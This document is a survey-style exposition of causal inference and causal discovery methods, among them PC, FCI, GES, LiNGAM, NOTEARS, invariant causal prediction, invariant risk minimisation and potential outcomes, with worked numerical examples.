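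Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, examine which assumptions are open to testing at all. One of their examples is a graph in which diet affects both body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol, with no other connection between the two. Depending on how much a researcher reads into this graph, it can stand for claims of increasing strength:

- Among people with the same diet, BMI and cholesterol are independent. A random sample is enough to test this.
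- People whom an experimenter assigns to a diet end up with the same distribution of cholesterol as people who choose that diet themselves. Testing this takes a randomised trial.
- The two BMIs that a person would have on two different diets are, taken together, independent of the two cholesterol levels that the person would have on them. No experiment can test this fully, because nobody can follow both diets at once.

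Some experiments can answer causal questions that an ordinary randomised trial cannot. Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl devised counterfactual randomisation, which can measure how a diet would affect people who would naturally have chosen a different one. But no experiment can measure the share of people for whom a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for recovery. Yang and Bareinboim conclude that stronger readings of a graph answer more questions but are harder to refute, so a researcher should assume no more than the question requires. For example, someone who only wants to know the average effect of a diet does not need the third claim about BMI and cholesterol.

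## The view that causal graphs can be learned from data

The methods for working out causal effects all start from a graph that an expert has drawn. From around 1990, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines argued that data can help determine this graph. Every DAG with missing arrows implies independences between its variables, so the independences found in a data set rule out many DAGs. The expert then only has to choose among the rest.

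Learning causal graphs from data matters most where experiments are too expensive, too slow or impossible. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) points out that observation has a good record in science. Kepler derived his laws from observations of the planets, and Darwin's *Origin of Species* contains only one experiment, on drifting seeds.

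The causal hierarchy theorem still allows a researcher to learn some causal facts from observational data alone, if they assume the Markov condition, causal sufficiency and faithfulness. The rival models behind the theorem either let one hidden noise variable drive everything, which causal sufficiency excludes, or add an effect that leaves no trace in the data, which faithfulness excludes.

### Which graphs the data cannot tell apart

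Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, illustrate the limits with three variables. For the chain A → B → C, the joint distribution factorises as P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | b). Bayes' rule lets us rewrite this without changing any probability:

P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | b) = P(b) · P(a | b) · P(c | b) = P(c) · P(b | c) · P(a | b)

The middle expression is the factorisation of the fork A ← B → C, and the last is that of the reversed chain A ← B ← C. The two chains and the fork can all produce the same distributions. The collider A → B ← C instead factorises as P(a) · P(c) · P(b | a, c), which makes A and C independent, whereas under faithfulness they are dependent in the chains and the fork.

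For larger graphs, Verma and Pearl proved that independences determine two features. One is the *skeleton*, which is the graph without its arrowheads. Independences determine it because no set of other variables d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, while any other two variables are always d-separated by their direct causes taken together.

The other feature is the set of *unshielded colliders*, meaning colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. If A and C are each joined to B but not to each other, then B is a collider between them exactly when no set containing B separates A from C.

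By the equivalence theorem given earlier, DAGs that share both features are Markov equivalent. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The collider A → B ← C is alone in its class. But if arrows join all three pairs, the six possible DAGs are all equivalent, so the data give no information about the arrows' directions. The same is true of an arrow between two variables considered on their own.

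A single diagram can represent a class of graphs. It has an arrow wherever an edge points the same way in every graph and a plain line wherever the direction differs.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds this diagram by testing for independences. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on the graph with arrows A → C, B → C and C → D, giving the algorithm only the data. For example, A and B could be unrelated risk factors for a disease C, and D a symptom of the disease.

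1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which gives six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence. Only A and B are independent, so delete the line A – B.
3. Test the pairs that still have a line, holding one neighbouring variable fixed. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D. Delete A – D and B – D, which leaves A – C, B – C and C – D.
4. Repeat with larger sets of neighbours. No remaining pair is independent given any set, so the skeleton is complete.
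5. Look for unshielded colliders. A and B are both joined to C but not to each other, and they were independent without holding C fixed. In a chain or a fork they would have been dependent, so C must be a collider: A → C ← B.
6. Orient the remaining lines where possible. The arrow D → C would make C a collider between A and D as well, but A and D became independent only when C was fixed, which does not happen at a collider. The arrow must therefore be C → D.

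PC recovers the whole graph here because no other DAG is equivalent to it. With data on the disease and the symptom alone, we could not tell which causes which. Adding data on two risk factors lets us infer, under the assumptions above, that the disease causes the symptom, so treating the symptom would not cure the disease.

For the chain A → B → C, the output is only the undirected graph A – B – C, but this can still be useful. IDA, a method Marloes Maathuis and colleagues devised in 2009, estimates an effect separately for each DAG in the class. In this example, A affects C in just one of the three DAGs, so the possible values for the effect of A on C include zero.

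In the worst case, PC needs p(p − 1) · 2^(p−3) tests for p variables, according to *Learning linear acyclic causal model including Gaussian noise using ancestral relationships* (2024), or 11,520 tests for ten variables and nearly 50 million for twenty. However, PC only conditions on neighbours, so it can handle tens of thousands of variables if each has few neighbours. When some tests give wrong results, PC's output can also depend on the order in which the variables are listed. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* describes PC-stable, a variant that avoids this by deleting edges only at the end of each round.

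If its assumptions hold and the test results are correct, PC returns the true equivalence class. Glymour and colleagues warn that with finite data there is in general no bound on the probability of error and no confidence interval for the graph.

PC relies mainly on faithfulness and gives no warning when that assumption fails. In the earlier example where the direct effect of X on Y exactly cancels its effect through M, X and Y are independent, so PC deletes the line between them. Because they are independent without conditioning on M, PC marks M as a collider and returns X → M ← Y. This graph omits the direct effect of X on Y and reverses the arrow from M to Y. It also fits the independences in the data perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

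### When common causes may be hidden

PC also assumes causal sufficiency. Suppose the true graph is A → B ← U → C ← D, but U is not recorded. The tests leave the lines A – B, B – C and C – D. A and C are independent without conditioning on B, so B is a collider and the line B – C needs an arrowhead at B. By the same reasoning, C is a collider between B and D, so B – C also needs an arrowhead at C. No DAG over the four recorded variables allows a line with arrowheads at both ends.

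The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), also due to Spirtes and his co-authors, treats this as a finding and returns B ↔ C, which means that B and C have a hidden common cause and neither causes the other. It puts small circles, meaning "undetermined", at the A end of A – B and the D end of C – D. A may cause B, share a hidden cause with it, or both, and no method that relies only on independences can determine which.

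FCI can also sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. In the disease example, if a hidden variable U affected both the disease C and the symptom D, conditioning on C would open the path A → C ← U → D and make A and D dependent. But A and D are independent given C in the data, so there is no such U, and the arrow from disease to symptom can be inferred without assuming causal sufficiency. The arrows from the risk factors to the disease are less certain, because a hidden common cause could replace either of them. Verma and Pearl call the disease a "genuine" cause of the symptom, and each risk factor a "potential" cause of the disease.

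FCI still assumes faithfulness, and if a test wrongly finds independence, FCI can place a wrong arrowhead, as PC can. Because FCI doesn't assume causal sufficiency, it usually leaves more of the graph undecided.

### Scoring whole graphs

Instead of testing independences one by one, we can give each graph a score for how well it fits the data and look for the best. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in one convention is

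BIC(G) = log L(G) − (k/2) · log n

where L(G) is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model with graph G, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of samples. The second term penalises complexity, since an extra arrow can never make the best fit worse. In a linear model, each arrow adds one parameter. With 1,000 samples, an arrow therefore raises the score only if it makes the data at least √1000 ≈ 32 times as likely.

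Trying every graph is rarely possible. There are 543 DAGs on four variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten, which would take a computer about 130 years to score at a billion graphs per second. More efficient exact methods exist, but *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) reports that they can handle only a few dozen variables.

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) makes the problem manageable by moving between equivalence classes in small steps. It starts with no arrows and keeps adding whichever arrow improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way. The score is a sum with one term per variable. Each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes, so adding or removing an arrow means recalculating only one term.

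With unlimited data and nearly the same assumptions as PC, GES reaches the true equivalence class, even though a greedy search could easily get stuck. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) notes that GES also relies on a model of how variables depend on each other, usually linear with Gaussian noise for continuous data.

If that model is wrong, GES returns the class that scores best under the wrong model. For example, let Y := X² + N, where X is symmetric around zero. X strongly affects Y, but their correlation is zero, so adding an edge between them does not improve a linear score. PC can also miss the edge if it uses correlation to test for independence, but a more general test would let it find the connection.

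### Using the noise to find the direction

We cannot tell from independences which of two variables is the cause, but we can use the noise to infer the direction if we assume something about the form of the equations.

Let X and N be independent fair coins with values −1 and 1, and let Y := X + N. Predicting Y from X by linear regression leaves the residual Y − X = N, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability whatever X is. Predicting X from Y leaves the residual X − Y/2, which is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, and −1 or 1 with equal probability when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. Only the regression in the causal direction, from X to Y, has a residual independent of the predictor.

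Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, used this asymmetry to recover entire graphs. Their model, LiNGAM, writes all the variables as a vector x with

x = Bx + e

where B contains the strengths of the arrows and e the independent noise terms. Rearranging gives e = (I − B)x, where I is the identity matrix. Independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, can then find B up to an ordering and scaling that acyclicity settles. The method assumes linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, but it does not need faithfulness.

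*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) later replaced the iterative search with a fixed number of steps. The algorithm finds a variable that none of the others cause, removes its influence from the rest and repeats. It is guaranteed to find the right causal order if the data strictly follow the model.

Gaussian noise removes the asymmetry. If X and N are Gaussian with equal variance, X + N and X − N are independent, so regression works as well from Y to X as from X to Y. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly Gaussian variables should be rare in linear systems, since a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if all of them are. But adding up many small influences brings the noise close to Gaussian, and the closer it gets, the more data it takes to find the causal direction.

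The same idea works for curved relationships. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, studied equations of the form

Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X

For most nonlinear functions f, no equation of this form fits in the reverse direction, even if the noise is Gaussian. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) extended this to graphs with many variables and proved that the full DAG is identifiable under mild conditions. PC can also be used first to find the equivalence class, and these methods can then use the noise to orient the remaining undirected edges.

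This result depends entirely on the assumed form of the equation. The coin data could also have come from a system in which Y causes X. Suppose Y takes the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and X is −1 if Y is −2, 1 if Y is 2, and decided by a coin toss if Y is 0. This system would produce the same data, and the regression test would still pick X as the cause. If we allow any function of the cause and the noise, we can always find a model with independent noise in both directions.

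Some causal discovery methods report when they fail to find a causal direction. The procedure in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009) gives an answer only if the model fits in exactly one direction. If the model fits in both or neither, the procedure returns "I do not know". DirectLiNGAM always returns an order for the variables, even when the noise is Gaussian and the order depends on chance features of the sample.

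### Turning the search into continuous optimisation

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their parameters, which is impossible when the choice is between separate graphs. Zheng and colleagues found a way to search for a graph by similar means. Their method, NOTEARS, represents a graph on d variables as a d × d matrix W of arrow strengths, with zero for a missing arrow. It looks for the W that best predicts each variable from its direct causes, as measured by squared error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, subject to

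tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

This equation holds exactly when the graph has no cycles. W∘W squares every entry of W, so positive and negative strengths cannot cancel. The diagonal entries of its kth power add up all routes that follow k arrows and return to their starting point, each weighted by the product of the squared strengths along it. The matrix exponential, exp, divides the kth power by k! and adds up the results, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal. The zeroth power contributes d, so subtracting d leaves only the weight of the cycles.

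For two variables joined by arrows of strength a in one direction and b in the other, the left-hand side is 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 1.09 if both strengths are 1, about 0.01 if one is 1 and the other 0.1, and zero only if an arrow is absent. An optimiser can therefore weaken a cycle gradually until it disappears. In practice, NOTEARS stops just short of zero and then deletes the weakest arrows. It may also stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

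Even the best solution may be the wrong graph. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, explain that the guarantee for squared error requires noise terms with nearly equal variances. Two variables show why. If ρ is their correlation, and we ignore the penalty on the entries, the average squared errors are:

X → Y: Var(X) + (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)

Y → X: Var(Y) + (1 − ρ²) · Var(X)

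The smaller total belongs to whichever arrow runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more. If the noise terms have equal variance, this is correct, since an effect has its own noise plus what it inherits from its cause. Otherwise there is no reason to expect it, and switching X from metres to millimetres can reverse the arrow. (Simulated data often have variances that increase along the arrows, a pattern called varsortability, which can flatter such methods.)

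With three variables, NOTEARS can return the wrong graph even when every effect has more variance than its causes. Ng and colleagues constructed a linear model with the arrows X₃ → X₂, X₃ → X₁ and X₂ → X₁ and noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The total squared error is 2 for the true graph but about 1.92 if the arrow between X₂ and X₁ is reversed. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS returned the wrong graph every time.

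*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) replaced squared error with a suitably penalised likelihood. Under faithfulness, this method recovers the Markov equivalence class, which is also what PC and GES are designed to recover. Continuous optimisation is thus a search method and does not itself provide information about the direction of arrows.

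### What experiments add

An intervention can distinguish DAGs that observation cannot. Suppose the observational data have left us with A – B – C, which stands for two chains and a fork. If we now change A and B responds, the graph must be A → B → C. If B does not respond, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C both remain. Intervening on B settles the matter in one go:

| Graph | What responds when we change B |
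| --- | --- |
| A → B → C | C only |
| A ← B ← C | A only |
| A ← B → C | both A and C |

*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives the general rule. We add a variable to the graph for each intervention, with an arrow to every variable that the intervention directly changes. If we also have observational data, two DAGs remain indistinguishable exactly when the enlarged graphs have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. For example, if we intervene on A, the fork A ← B → C gains the collider I → A ← B, where I records whether the intervention took place. This distinguishes it from the chain A → B → C, which has no collider at A.

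Interventions can narrow the equivalence class even when they don't fix a variable's value. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "hard" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, from "soft" ones, which change how it responds to them.

Biologists can now switch off or weaken thousands of genes, one at a time, and measure how the others respond. Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, designed a discovery method for data on this scale. It learns an order for the variables and a probability for each arrow, and allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, so cycles cannot arise. It scores a graph by

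Σ_r Σ_j log p(x_j | pa_j)

averaged over the data from each experiment r, where j runs over the variables that the experimenter left alone. (There is also a penalty on the number of arrows.) If the experimenter has switched off a gene, its activity says nothing about its usual causes, so the score omits that term. The gene still counts as a possible cause of the others.

PACER assumes causal sufficiency and a correct record of which variables each experiment changed. If switching off one gene also directly disturbs another, PACER may wrongly infer an arrow between the two. Chen and colleagues do not need this record because they infer each experiment's targets along with the graph. Even if its assumptions hold, PACER returns one DAG from the class that the experiments do not rule out, so some of its arrows may be arbitrary.

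### Pretrained discovery models

All of the methods above start afresh with each data set. A newer approach trains a neural network on a large number of simulated data sets and then applies it to real ones. Training repeats three steps:

1. A simulator draws a random SCM and generates a table of data from it.
2. The network reads the table and outputs a probability for every possible arrow.
3. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the true graph, which the simulator knows, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

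The trained network can produce a graph for a new table of data almost at once, without a search. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022) introduced AVICI, an early model of this kind. The argument for this approach is that writing a simulator of, say, a gene network may be easier than building the same knowledge into an algorithm.

*TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on a wide range of graphs, functions, noise distributions and table sizes. The network alternates between comparing columns, which shows how variables depend on each other, and comparing rows, which shows how each variable is distributed. Each cell has a marker for whether an experimenter set its value, so the network can use both observational and experimental data. Training does not forbid cycles in the graphs the network outputs, but the user can remove them afterwards.

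Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, used more of the older methods in their network. It receives statistics about each pair of variables, including some that differ between the two directions, and predicts separately whether an arrow exists and which way it points. It then revises these predictions using groups of three variables, where chains and colliders show up. The network outputs a separate probability that each pair has a hidden common cause, so it does not assume causal sufficiency.

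Training a network on simulated data does not remove the limits on what can be inferred from data. Suppose a simulator produces only linear models with Gaussian noise, in which X → Y and Y → X are equally common and generate the same distributions. The network can then do no better than give each direction a probability of 50%. If the simulator instead gives all noise terms the same variance, the network can learn that effects vary more than causes, and may then apply this rule to real datasets where it is false.

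These models therefore depend on the simulator as PC depends on faithfulness and LiNGAM on linearity. Blöbaum and colleagues describe the training data as a prior, a set of assumptions that the model applies to any new table. Li and colleagues do not claim that TabCausal can find a unique DAG from every kind of observational data. If the real system is unlike anything in the simulations, these models still return a full table of probabilities, which may be confident but wrong.

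A wide range of simulations makes such a mismatch less likely and lets one network draw on several kinds of evidence at once, but it also makes the assumptions harder to inspect. A biologist can judge whether it is reasonable to assume no hidden common causes, but would find it much harder to judge whether millions of simulated systems resemble the one under study. AVICI, for one, has no theoretical guarantee of its performance.

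## The view that machine learning should be built on causal mechanisms

Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters, Yoshua Bengio and others argue that causal structure should shape how machines learn to predict, even when the task isn't causal. Most learning methods assume that every example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, theorems guarantee that some algorithms approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow. These guarantees no longer apply under distribution shift, when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data.

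*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for photos of cows and camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the classifier can do well in training by labelling green landscapes as cows, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. A test set from the same collection would not reveal the problem, and training on more photos of the same kind would not fix it. Schölkopf and his co-authors propose looking for parts of the distribution that stay fixed when others change, and expect causal mechanisms to be such parts.

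### Independent causal mechanisms

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with the altitude and temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, even if one has more high stations than the other. Here are some invented figures for two such countries:

| | First country | Second country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(high) | 50% | 10% |
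| P(cold given high) | 90% | 90% |
| P(cold given low) | 20% | 20% |
| P(cold) | 55% | 27% |
| P(high given cold) | 82% | 33% |

A model that predicts temperature from altitude carries over from one country to the other, but a model trained in the first country to predict altitude from temperature would give a cold station in the second an 82% chance of being at high altitude, when the right figure is 33%.

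The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalises this example. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes, and the principle holds that mechanisms are independent in two senses:

- **Influence.** Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they are. This is the modularity assumption.
- **Information.** Knowing one mechanism tells us nothing about the others. For example, a list of the stations' altitudes gives no hint of how fast air cools with height.

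Independent mechanisms do not make the variables themselves independent, and altitude and temperature remain strongly correlated.

Mechanisms are not random variables, so the information sense of independence needs its own definition. One definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their descriptions together saves no space over compressing them separately. Nobody can compute this length in general, so practical methods use narrower measures.

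This independence usually fails in the reverse direction. Let X be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let Y := X². The distribution of X contains no information about the squaring. But the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is the slope of √y, the function that recovers X from Y. The distribution of the effect therefore contains information about the function that maps it back to the cause. This asymmetry can help to find the causal direction even when there is no noise.

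### Sparse shifts

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) adds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. For example, the two countries above differ in only one factor of P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude), but in both factors of P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature).

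If the hypothesis is right, a model built from causal mechanisms can adapt to a new setting by relearning one or two of them, which should take fewer examples than relearning everything. The hypothesis also offers another way to find causal directions, since the factorisation with fewer changes is more likely to be the causal one. Bengio and co-authors used a related idea for causal discovery, that a causal model should adapt faster after an intervention than a purely predictive one.

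Whether a change is sparse depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a finger moves and makes a cube fall. The only outside change is to the finger's position, and the fall follows from unchanged physics. In a video of the scene, however, many pixels change, and a change of lighting can alter all of them.

Independent mechanisms can change separately, but they can also change together, so their independence does not imply the hypothesis. For example, a new hospital may differ from the old one in its patients, equipment and staff all at once.

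### Invariant causal prediction

To find out what stays fixed, a learner needs data from more than one setting, or *environment*, such as different hospitals, years or experiments. Machine learning researchers often shuffle all their data together, which discards the information about which environment each example came from.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use environments to find the direct causes of a target variable Y. If no environment changes the mechanism of Y, then the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in all of them. Invariant causal prediction looks for sets of inputs with this property:

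1. For every set S of inputs, including the empty set, test whether P(Y | S) is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the inputs that all of these sets have in common.

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with Y := X₁ + N_Y and X₂ := Y + N₂, where both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the tests give:

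| Set S | Best prediction of Y, first environment | Best prediction of Y, second environment | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0, error variance 2 | 0, error variance 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁, error variance 1 | X₁, error variance 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.83 X₂ | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂, error variance 0.5 | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets pass, and the method takes their intersection, which correctly leaves only X₁. The larger set also contains X₂, and it passes because neither environment disturbs the mechanism of X₂.

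If each test rejects a true invariance with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable the method returns is a direct cause of Y. This holds because the true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only direct causes. The guarantee does not require faithfulness, and the researcher does not need to know which variables each environment changed.

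However, the method may return only some of the causes, or none. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method returns no causes. Peters and colleagues proved that, in linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, the method finds every direct cause if each input is fixed on its own in some environment, at a value other than its usual average. A single extra environment that randomly disturbs the noise of all the inputs at once is also enough. The number of sets doubles with each added input and passes a billion at 30, so researchers may have to narrow down the inputs first.

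The guarantee holds only if the mechanism of Y, including its noise, stays fixed. In its basic form, the method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that somebody has already defined. This does not work for photos, because no set of individual pixels is the cause of a label. Invariant risk minimisation instead learns features for which the best way of predicting the label is the same in every environment. Its objective is to

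minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible choice for Φ in every environment e

where Φ turns the input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and R_e is the average error in environment e. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one set of photos and 90% in another. The best way to use the background then differs between the two sets, so the constraint rules it out. The shape of the animal can satisfy the constraint.

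This problem is hard to solve because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero when scaling the prediction up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. IRMv1 relaxes the original problem by replacing the constraint with a penalty of weight λ, which allows small violations. The penalty covers only rescaling, so a predictor can satisfy it even if a nonlinear adjustment to its output would reduce the error in one environment but not in another.

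A three-variable example shows how the penalty works. Let

X₁ := N₁, Y := X₁ + N_Y, X₂ := Y + N₂

where N₁ and N_Y have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and N₂ always has variance 1. Ordinary regression relies almost entirely on X₂, with a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If somebody then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction is wildly wrong. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the penalty in an environment is zero when

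σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

This can hold for both values of σ² only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Predicting zero every time gives a larger error than predicting X₁, so with a large λ the learned predictor is close to X₁, the direct cause. Invariant causal prediction does not suit this example because the noise in Y differs between environments. With squared error, invariant risk minimisation needs only the average of Y given the features to stay the same across environments.

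Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, features that predict invariantly in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments do so in all environments, where d is the number of inputs and r the number of independent features. For 100 inputs and 10 features, that means more than 100 environments, although two were often enough in their experiments. They tried and failed to extend the theorem to nonlinear features, which image recognition requires. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects a predictor that generalises worse than an available alternative.

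### Causal representation learning

A more ambitious aim is to recover both the causal variables and their graph from raw data such as pixels or text. Causal representation learning assumes that the learner is given only observations of the form X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where an SCM links the variables S₁, …, Sₙ and G is unknown. In the example of the finger and the cube, the variables include the positions of both, and G is the process that turns the variables into an image.

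Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the variables. Suppose that images of a ball depend on its height H and its brightness L, which are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

P = (H + L)/√2 and Q = (H − L)/√2

Like height and brightness, P and Q are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and they determine the image just as well. We can't tell from images alone, however many we have, which pair is the real one. The choice matters because changing P alone would change both the height and the brightness, while lifting the ball changes only its height.

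If G is linear and the variables are not Gaussian, independent component analysis can find the variables, as in LiNGAM. If G can be any invertible function, the ambiguity returns for every continuous distribution. We can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, mix the variables as above and stretch the results back. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions. This is the central negative result about nonlinear independent component analysis. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that infinitely many solutions fit the same data.

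Even the best methods recover the variables only up to their order and units. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) expresses this as

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

where Z* are the true variables, Z the learned ones, π a reordering and each ψ_j an invertible function of one variable. Some theorems guarantee only that the learner separates blocks of variables, such as everything about the finger from everything about the cube.

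Interventions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that in a second set of images the variance of H has doubled and L is unchanged. H and L are still independent, but P and Q are now correlated, so a learner can reject P and Q. Pairs of images from before and after a change can also help. If only the height changed, H differs between the two images and L does not, whereas P and Q both differ. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists uniqueness results for both kinds of data, including some for nonlinear G and interventions on unknown variables.

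Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove one such theorem for linear models. The causal variables Z and the observations X follow

Z = AᵀZ + ν

X = BZ

where A contains the strengths of the arrows in an acyclic graph and ν the independent noise terms. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The matrix B preserves all the information in Z.
- One environment has no interventions. For every two causal variables, some other environment intervenes on one but not the other, and another does the reverse. The learner does not need to know which variables each environment changes.
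- The data include two noise levels, and the ratio between a variable's two noise variances is different for every variable. This plays the same role as doubling the variance of H but not of L.

The graph, the causal variables, B and the targets of the interventions are then unique, up to the order and scale of the variables. The theorem requires neither faithfulness nor Gaussian noise. It also needs few environments, because each can include interventions on many variables. For example, six environments are enough for 20 variables if each variable is a target in a different set of three environments, since there are exactly 20 such sets. With interventions on one variable at a time, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

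The linear equation for X is a severe restriction because pixels do not depend linearly on an object's position. According to Lee and colleagues, most other uniqueness theorems assume interventions on every causal variable, one at a time. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) assumes that the graph and the targets are known. Biologists who switch off several genes at once may have suitable data, but photos collected from the internet do not come divided into environments with known differences.

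### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The information sense of independence also yields a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the unlabelled inputs can help if the input is an effect of the target, but not if it is a cause.

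Suppose X causes Y, as when a biologist predicts from a gene's sequence how a cell will splice it. Unlabelled inputs improve only the estimate of P(X), which contains no information about P(Y | X). In Bayesian terms, let θ describe the distribution of the cause and φ the mechanism. If our prior beliefs about the two are independent, then

P(θ, φ | data) ∝ [P(θ) · P(inputs | θ)] · [P(φ) · P(labels | labelled inputs, φ)]

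An unlabelled input affects only the first bracket, so it doesn't change our beliefs about the mechanism. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) confirms this in simulations.

Recognising handwritten digits goes from effect to cause, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture of ten parts:

P(X) = Σ_y P(y) · P(X | y)

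If each digit forms a cluster of similar images, unlabelled images reveal the clusters, and a few labels are enough to show which digit each cluster represents. But the unlabelled images may not help, because clusters can overlap and people write some digits in more than one way. When Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues reanalysed published benchmarks, the results broadly fitted their prediction.

The inputs often include both causes and effects. A doctor may diagnose a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and test results, which are effects. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes that everything useful in the unlabelled data then lies in the distribution of the effects given the causes. In this example, the algorithm should look for clusters of test results among patients with the same risk factors.

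The causal direction also determines how to correct a model after a shift. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those who test positive are ill. In a second clinic, where 50% have it, 90% of those who test positive are ill. A model that learned P(disease | result) in the first clinic is therefore wrong in the second. But P(result | disease) is the same in both, so we can use Bayes' rule to get the right answer once we know how common the disease is in the second clinic.

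The causal direction of a task is not always clear. An image's label is a cause of the image if it records what the writer intended, but an effect if it records what somebody saw in the image. Lange and Kording (2025) report in *Causality in the human niche* that machine learning researchers disagree about whether categories cause the observed data or the reverse.

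## The view that less than a structural causal model is enough

Many statisticians and economists estimate causal effects without writing down a structural causal model. They accept that causal conclusions need causal assumptions, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies, but they think an SCM assumes more than most questions require. The statistician Donald Rubin and the economist Guido Imbens work with potential outcomes and rarely use graphs. Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson use graphs but assume less about the noise. The statistician Philip Dawid avoids counterfactuals.

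### Potential outcomes

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. Each person would have outcome Y(1) with a treatment and outcome Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. Researchers in this tradition therefore treat causal inference as a problem of missing data, and usually estimate an average effect over many people.

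Wang and colleagues illustrate the necessary assumptions with a job-training programme. The treatment must come in only one version, which is doubtful for vaguely defined treatments such as a change in body weight. One person's treatment must also not affect another person's outcome. This assumption fails for vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people, and for a training programme if its graduates take jobs that others would have got.

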